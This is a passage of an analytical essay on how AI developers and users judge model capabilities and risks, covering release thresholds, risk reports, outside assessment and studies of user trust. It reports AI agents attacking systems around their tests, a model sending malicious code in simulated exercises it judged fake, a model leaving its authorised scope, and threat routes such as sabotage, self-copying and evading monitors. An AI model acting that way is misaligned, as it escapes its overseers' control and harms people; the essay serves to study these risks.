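The threshold for a risk level describes what a model could do in the real world, but testers usually have only stand-in tasks. If a model fails a very easy task, that can rule out a capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. Open Philanthropy has asked researchers for more tests on which a strong result would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm.

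Many models now pass the easy tests for a capability before anyone has run a hard enough one. The developer can then say only that it can't rule the capability out. That is true of a model with a 3% chance of having the capability and of one with a 90% chance, so the developer also needs to decide how small a chance it can ignore.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence alone can't answer this kind of question. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength of evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting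 a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as taking precautions against a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss from doing nothing is 50p and the expected loss from needless precautions is 1 − p. Precautions are worth taking when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%). If the precautions would prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises to about 4%.

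In the earlier example, a developer thought there was a 5% chance that a model was harmful, and a clean test result lowered that to 1.6%, just below the 2% cut-off for taking precautions. If most harmful models recognised the test and behaved well, the same result would lower the probability only to 4.7%, and precautions would be worth taking. Two people could agree on these probabilities and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thought a missed danger was only 10 times as bad as needless precautions would not take precautions until the probability passed 9%.

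Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who states a probability is still accepting a claim that the evidence supports that number. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make before they calculate anything. In her example, three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists who count borderline cases as cancer miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. People who grade a model's transcripts for sabotage face the same choice with every borderline run.

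Jeffrey's advice still seems worth following where possible, because a reader who has the probability can decide for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters. But Rudner and Douglas are right that judgements about error still affect the number. Douglas later argued that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence someone demands, but aren't evidence themselves. A developer may reasonably want strong evidence before delaying a profitable release, but the lost profit is no reason to believe the model is safe.

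### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. The protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't determined that Opus 4 could do this. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the capability for every earlier model, but concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4 and applied the protections as a precaution.

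OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Mint, it also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

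By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen material about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser when someone opened a web page. It gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account as well.

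These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on a stand-in task, because Astra did the kind of thing the threshold describes. They still don't quite show that Astra meets the threshold's exact wording, which requires zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. OpenAI had to infer that success against a browser and an operating system would carry over to other targets. That inference is reasonable, and wrongly rejecting it would have had serious consequences.

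OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it as Critical. Its first announcement, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, had led to pauses. Confirming the level didn't stop the release because OpenAI by then believed its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The decision to release therefore depended more on tests of the safeguards than on tests of capability.

One of those tests found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past a 91.5% refusal rate at least once in eight tries. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on refusals alone, and it has other protections, including classifiers, account restrictions and monitoring.

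OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a hacking test instead of solving the assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in AISI's simulated exercises, which Astra usually called fake, it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders 32% of the time. OpenAI's test, modelled on one incident, was therefore a poor guide to Astra's behaviour in AISI's exercises, which were modelled on another.

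The precautions also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When the safeguards flag an action, people using ChatGPT may have to review it before the model continues, while tasks that run through other companies' software stop. These interruptions are the harm from false alarms in Rudner's argument, and OpenAI decided in advance to accept more of them than it would like.

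OpenAI based its next release decision on the model's propensities. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical capability because it trusted the safeguards and the model's alignment, but the newer model's alignment results were worse.

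### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic used to rely mainly on thresholds. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed one and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models.

Anthropic kept rating the risk from misalignment as very low, even when it said the risk had risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated that model's risk "very low but not negligible". In April 2026 the company rated Mythos Preview's risk very low, but higher than for previous models. A reader who followed only the rating would have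 missed this increase.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the choice depended partly on whether overstating or understating the risk would be worse. The company also said it had no plans to release Model 2, its most capable internal model, but wasn't slowing development broadly. It paused outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training because of the incidents, not the new rating.

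When the word used to describe a risk changes, it is hard to say what should be done differently. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as taking needless precautions, precautions are worth taking at any probability above 0.01%. Risks of 0.005% and 1% might both be called "very low", but only the second would justify precautions. Unless Anthropic gives at least a rough range of probabilities, readers can't tell whether it believes the risk is above such a threshold.

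Anthropic also raised a second rating in the same report, for a reason unrelated to the models' capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic had assessed the risk of chemical and biological weapons in its February report, before it knew about this gap, and it revised that assessment in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the change affected the category of "non-novel" weapons, and the new rating was no higher than "low". The February assessment had relied on the filters, which shows how much a rating can depend on assumptions that no test of the model would check.

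### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule something out, because a saturated test can't provide any reassurance.

Anthropic has reached this point with its tests of whether models could automate AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model beat the best human results on every task in the set. The threshold in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is much higher than anything those tasks require. A model crosses it if it can replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but was less confident than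 it had been about any earlier model.

When the tasks stop being informative, developers ask their staff to judge the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR reviewed the survey and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Under the 50-to-1 ratio in the earlier example, a 40% chance would call for precautions, but a 0.1% chance wouldn't.

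Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result toward lower risk, even if every conversation was fair. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and introduction that it was for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

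METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence for the conclusion, but much of it became available only after the release, so that part couldn't have justified releasing the model.

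Staff may also be poor judges of how much a model helps them. METR's controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity made it sceptical of such self-reports. Even an accurate report wouldn't directly measure the pace of progress. Anthropic thinks a fourfold increase in how much each person gets done would not double the pace of research, because the returns diminish. For example, if half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, writing the code four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

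The August report combined several kinds of evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of its new production code. It said this had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research the same but was less confident in it. By then the main question was how much faster the company was moving than it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

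### The argument in the August report

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had committed to writing risk reports "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The company argues that the overall risk is low even if the model may have a dangerous ability, instead of trying to prove that the model lacks it.

The August argument about misalignment begins with eight ways in which a model could use its position inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe. For example, it could do poor safety research on purpose, leave hidden flaws in code for a later model to use, copy itself to outside computers, or influence decisions in a government. Anthropic then considers three kinds of misalignment that could arise naturally. For each, it asks how likely the problem is, how much harm it would lead to, and how likely the harm is to get past the company's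 defences. Multiplying the three answers gives the risk:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it? | How much harm would it lead to? | How likely is the harm to get past the defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because testers have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low | Low | Low |

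Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. One is that the eight routes include the important ones, and the other is that nobody is likely to have deliberately made a model misaligned without the company noticing.

For unknown misalignment across many situations, Anthropic gives four reasons to think the probability is very low:

1. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it.
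2. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic says that it is less confident about this since the Hugging Face incident.
3. A model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and then badly in use.
4. The company's alignment tests give such a problem many chances to show itself.

The case for the company's defences also depends on several claims all being true: a model that wanted to cause harm would probably have to try several times, at least some attempts would happen where monitors are running, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. Anthropic admits that deliberately poor work is an exception because it is inherently hard to detect.

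Setting the argument out like this lets a critic attack one step instead of the whole rating. It also shows how much depends on the single claim that the models are unlikely to be able to act or reason in misaligned ways without leaving evidence. The monitoring argument depends on it, as do the first and last of the four reasons, which treat a lack of evidence as evidence that the problem is absent.

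Because several steps depend on the same claim, multiplying their probabilities can make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose an unknown problem has a 5% chance of existing and a 5% chance of getting past the monitors. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.25%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding, in which case both figures should be 50%. The combined risk is then 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 1.5%, which is six times as high. These numbers are invented, but any argument in which one mistaken assumption weakens several steps has this flaw.

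The summer's incidents are also relevant to the monitoring argument. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

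The incidents don't directly refute the argument, because its reasoning about repeated attempts mainly concerns models working inside Anthropic. But the models in these incidents took many harmful steps where nobody was watching closely, which weakens the claim that at least some attempts would happen where monitors are running.

### Developers as their own judges

Critics complained well before 2026 that companies' published results often didn't support their conclusions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. On one, o3 scored close to the maximum, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why it judged from these results that o3 was just short of that point, or what result would have changed its judgment. o3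 may well have been short of it, since knowledge tests leave out most of the practical work, but a reader couldn't have concluded that from the results.

A company's choice of scoring rule can also change how worrying a result looks. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt per task. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which someone trying to misuse a model could usually make, and got about 0.72.

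Critics also object that companies move their thresholds as models approach them. In its February 2026 survey, Anthropic asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, while version 3.1 of its policy refers to replacing the whole research and engineering staff. According to Mint, the company's February update also scaled back a pledge to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, shortly after Astra came close to the top level.

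Anthropic replies that a developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe if rivals with weaker safeguards carried on. That could be right, and it would be a reason to continue despite a high risk, but not a reason to think the risk is low. If a company decides that the drawbacks of acting on a threshold are too great, it can say so and leave the threshold where it was, so that readers still learn that the model crossed it.

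Some changes to thresholds are improvements. A definition written in 2023 may turn out to be too vague to apply or describe an ability that matters less than people expected. A change is easier to trust if the company made it before seeing the new model's results and also reports how the model does under the old definition.

The most basic objection is that the companies judge themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, consists of the company's own leaders. Even honest leaders could set the threshold for precautions in the wrong place, because a developer loses most from a needless delay, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a missed danger would harm society 50 times as much as a false alarm would, but would harm the company only five times as much. Precautions would then benefit society once the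 probability of danger exceeded about 2%, but would benefit the company only above about 17%.

The companies can answer that they publish findings that damage them. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters and raised two of its own ratings. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, found the August report moderately reassuring overall because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed so many mistakes in it. That is a fair point, but he recognises that it assumes the company hasn't left out the worst ones. Anthropic has also delayed some work out of caution. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also admits that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks as false alarms. An outsider with no deadline might be less likely to make that kind of error.

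### METR's proposals

METR has tried several forms of outside assessment. Sometimes it reviews a company's own argument, as it did with the survey of Anthropic's staff. METR says that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Unlike a review of documents, this kind of test can show whether someone trying to get past the monitors succeeds.

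METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies could begin operating without authorisation. METR used some private information to examine each company's internal use of AI over a fixed period, rather than one model before its release. This suits the risk better because an agent inside the company can cause harm months before the model's public release. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

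Its proposal for future assessments has three parts. METR wants outside assessors to examine:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
- **Control:** whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

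Anthropic's August report relies most on the company's own judgement at these points. The first two concern whether models can hide what they do, and the third would replace a staff survey with an outside estimate. In July METR also described what independent researchers should try to learn after a misalignment incident, what access they might need, and how they should share the results. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they begin to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It suggests that they give regulators some of the information in confidence, such as signs that an employee might misuse the model.

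METR accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access to models and free use of them. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could also veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or ask for any redactions, and its later agreement with METR excludes a veto over findings on risk. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could still decline to take part next time, which matters when interpreting results that include only willing companies.

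An outside assessor could give a better estimate of the probability of harm, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. METR presents its proposal as a way to inform the public. A developer that accepted METR's estimate but weighed the tradeoffs differently could still release the model.

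## What do users infer from a model's successes and failures?

Few users read system cards or risk reports. Most learn what a model can do by giving it tasks and looking at the results. They then have to guess how it would do on tasks they haven't tried, and those guesses determine which tasks they give it.

### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f would answer question x correctly, after the person has seen it answer a different question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier belief, b(x | f), shows how much that one answer changed their mind.

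The researchers measured such changes by surveying people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the models. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, and the dataset has 18,972 examples.

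For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for instance, is unlikely to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to select more of them. Given one pair that changed the typical respondent's estimate and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple model given only whether the first answer was right. People's generalizations are therefore fairly predictable from the content of the questions. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds in 46% of cases and right answers in 32%.

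### When the better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can't do anything else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind.

Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 questions on each of two kinds of calculus, and first tries two models on arithmetic and multivariable calculus. Model A fails the calculus trial, so the user gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 60 right. Model B passes both trials, so the user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

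Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question, but in use it is right only 80% of the time, compared with 100% for Model A. Whether the user is worse off with Model B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the models are equally useful, because Model B's 80 right answers minus its 20 wrong ones equal Model A's 60 right answers. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, Model B is worth only 80 − (3 × 20) = 20. A user who knew about the gap in Model B's ability would have got 80 right answers and no wrong ones.

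Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well these predictions matched each model's actual answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569, and Alpaca the worst, at 0.466. For a user who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392. They conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can "perform worse on the instances people choose to use them for".

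These scores only partly support that conclusion. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the model's wrong answers. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers there were, because the researchers divide by the best score that a user with perfect foresight could get from the same model. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's. Someone who asked both models the same questions would still get far fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The scores do suggest that people are no better at predicting a strong model's errors than a weak one's. People may be slightly worse at it, since the larger versions of Llama-2 also scored a little below the smaller ones.

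### What people expect of an AI

People have expectations about AI before they see any answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment with 203 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". For the AI scores, the researchers used versions of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, two language-model systems of the time, chosen to match the other people's accuracy on each topic.

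A third of the participants never saw the real scores. On average, they expected the AI to answer 3.0 more questions correctly than they had themselves, and another person to answer 0.8 more. The others saw the real scores after every set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then much more slowly. After all 16 sets, they still expected a high-scoring AI to answer about 0.6 more questions correctly than an equally accurate person.

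Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be closely related. Their estimates for different topics were much more strongly correlated for an AI than for a person, although the true correlations were similar. After one round with a low-scoring AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics. Their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low, so lowering those estimates made them less accurate.

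People also tend to assume that problems that are hard for people are hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems people found hard than the ones they found easy.

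One group of 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, predictions were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore gave a problem's difficulty for people about half as much weight when judging ChatGPT, but they should have given it none for this model. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

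Such beliefs can lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants each decided 60 times whether to give a task to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones. Participants therefore did best by giving easy tasks to humans and hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55% of participants ended up dividing the tasks this way, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the comparison suggests that companies could reduce the problem by making their products seem less human.

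People make a similar assumption about an AI's choices. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would decide on a person's behalf, including how to share money. On average, they expected its choices to be more humanlike than they actually were. Users may therefore misjudge how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

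### Mistakes that no person would make

Some errors damage trust more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands questions. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice about where in the car to install one, or about the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the installation advice is a more understandable mistake.

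The researchers showed 451 current or expectant parents real errors of the more understandable kind, and showed 454 others errors that were equally useless but stranger. The stranger errors reduced confidence in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the Dewey chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about six people (1.3%) and 15 people (3.3%), respectively, went on to use Dewey, so the difference in actual use is much less certain.

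Dewey's answers are usually helpful, so Dreyfuss and Raux think these parents were rejecting a good tool for a bad reason. But the parents had seen only its failures, so they had good reason to lose some confidence. They lost extra confidence because an error was strange, and that part of their reaction is questionable.

In 2015, well before today's AI assistants, Dietvorst and colleagues published work on "algorithm aversion". *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) summarises it as showing that a few visible errors can sharply reduce trust in an algorithm, by more than Bayes' rule would justify, even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative.

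Users can reasonably react more strongly to a model's failures than to its successes. Suppose a user thinks a model is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Another right answer should raise the estimate to 10/11, or about 91%. A wrong answer should lower it to 9/11, or about 82%. The wrong answer should change the estimate nine times as much as the right answer because it is much more surprising.

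Users can also trust a model too much when they don't notice an error. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

### From grammar to travel plans

Biswas and colleagues studied how an AI assistant's performance on one task affects what people expect of it on the next. They had 240 American adults use an assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, with the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers instead of using a real model, so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on images. In each of ten trials per task, participants decided whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer,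 and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Some of this could come from people who rate everything highly. But the assistant's real accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the analysis left out the participant's own earlier estimate. Because the order of the tasks was random, differences in how generously people rate can't easily explain that.

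Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. Participants didn't know that the researchers had set the accuracy separately for each task, and the analysis of 591 models mentioned earlier found that real models that do well on one test often do well on others. So it makes sense to expect a bit more from an assistant that has just done well. How much more depends on how closely a real model's abilities are related, which this experiment didn't measure.

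Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers calculated the required change from what participants said, at the start of each task, they would believe after one right answer or one wrong one. Participants were more likely to use the assistant when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability.

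Trials varied widely around the average. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the data and found that participants didn't change their estimate in 67.3% of trials. In the rest, they changed it by about 95% of the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

The researchers warn against concluding from this that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention. Suppose someone's real belief starts at 62% and falls by 3 points after each of three wrong answers, but they round every report to the nearest 10. They would report 60, 60, 60 and then 50. An analysis of only the trials where the report changed would find a 10-point drop, although the belief fell by just 3 points on that trial. Rounding should roughly even out over many trials, so it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Participants may also have ignored some results or not bothered to report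 small changes, but the data can't separate these explanations.

At least some participants seem not to have learned from the results. Those who never changed an estimate in 30 trials ended each task with estimates an average of 29.5 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. The results they saw had contradicted their estimates about as much as other participants' results had contradicted theirs. The reanalysis concerns changes within a task, so it doesn't affect the finding about carry-over.

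### Programmers who thought they were faster

It is harder to judge whether a model saves time than whether an answer is right. People usually do a job only once, either with AI or without it, so they have to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested such guesses at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

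The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. When the study ended, they thought it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A job that takes two hours without AI would have taken them about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

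The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be close to zero. The evidence that the programmers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is very different from the 20% time saving they believed they had made. But these programmers knew their projects unusually well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the slowdown may not apply to other work or later models.

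METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the time needed by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results very weak evidence and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

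Programmers may still have some idea which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated from the experiment's data that AI reduced task time by 12% where programmers had expected it to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project.

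There are reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

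Records of what people produce avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but noted that others at METR disagreed. The estimate is based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Becker and colleagues had avoided measuring the amount of code because AI can make a program longer without making it do more.

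People can misjudge the benefits of AI on very simple tasks too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group predicted how much time and effort tasks would take with and without AI. Another group did the tasks, after being randomly assigned to use AI or work alone. People overestimated how much AI would help with simple tasks, some as easy as naming an Olympic medallist.

### Are these errors?

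Many of these expectations are sensible starting points, because a user new to a model has little to go on except other AI systems and other people. How hard a task is for people may predict one model's errors well and another's poorly. These guesses become more of a problem when people keep relying on them after seeing evidence against them, as some participants did after 60 decisions in the experiment with easy and hard tasks.

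But that mistake only slightly reduced the number of successes. Across ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, the best division of work would produce an average of 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for using the AI every time. Someone could easily miss a difference of about one success in 20 tasks, or reasonably decide that dividing the work wasn't worth the trouble. The programmers' mistake is harder to excuse as a shortcut because they misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect, although they had no direct way to check their beliefs.

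Several findings depend on old models. In 2023, people were wrong to rate an AI above an equally accurate person at trivia. Someone who expects a 2026 model to beat them at trivia will usually be right, since the best models score above 90% on much harder general-knowledge tests. Dreyfuss and Raux say that the ChatGPT 3.5 results aren't meant to describe the best models. A newer model's errors might follow human difficulty more closely, which would make it more accurate to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

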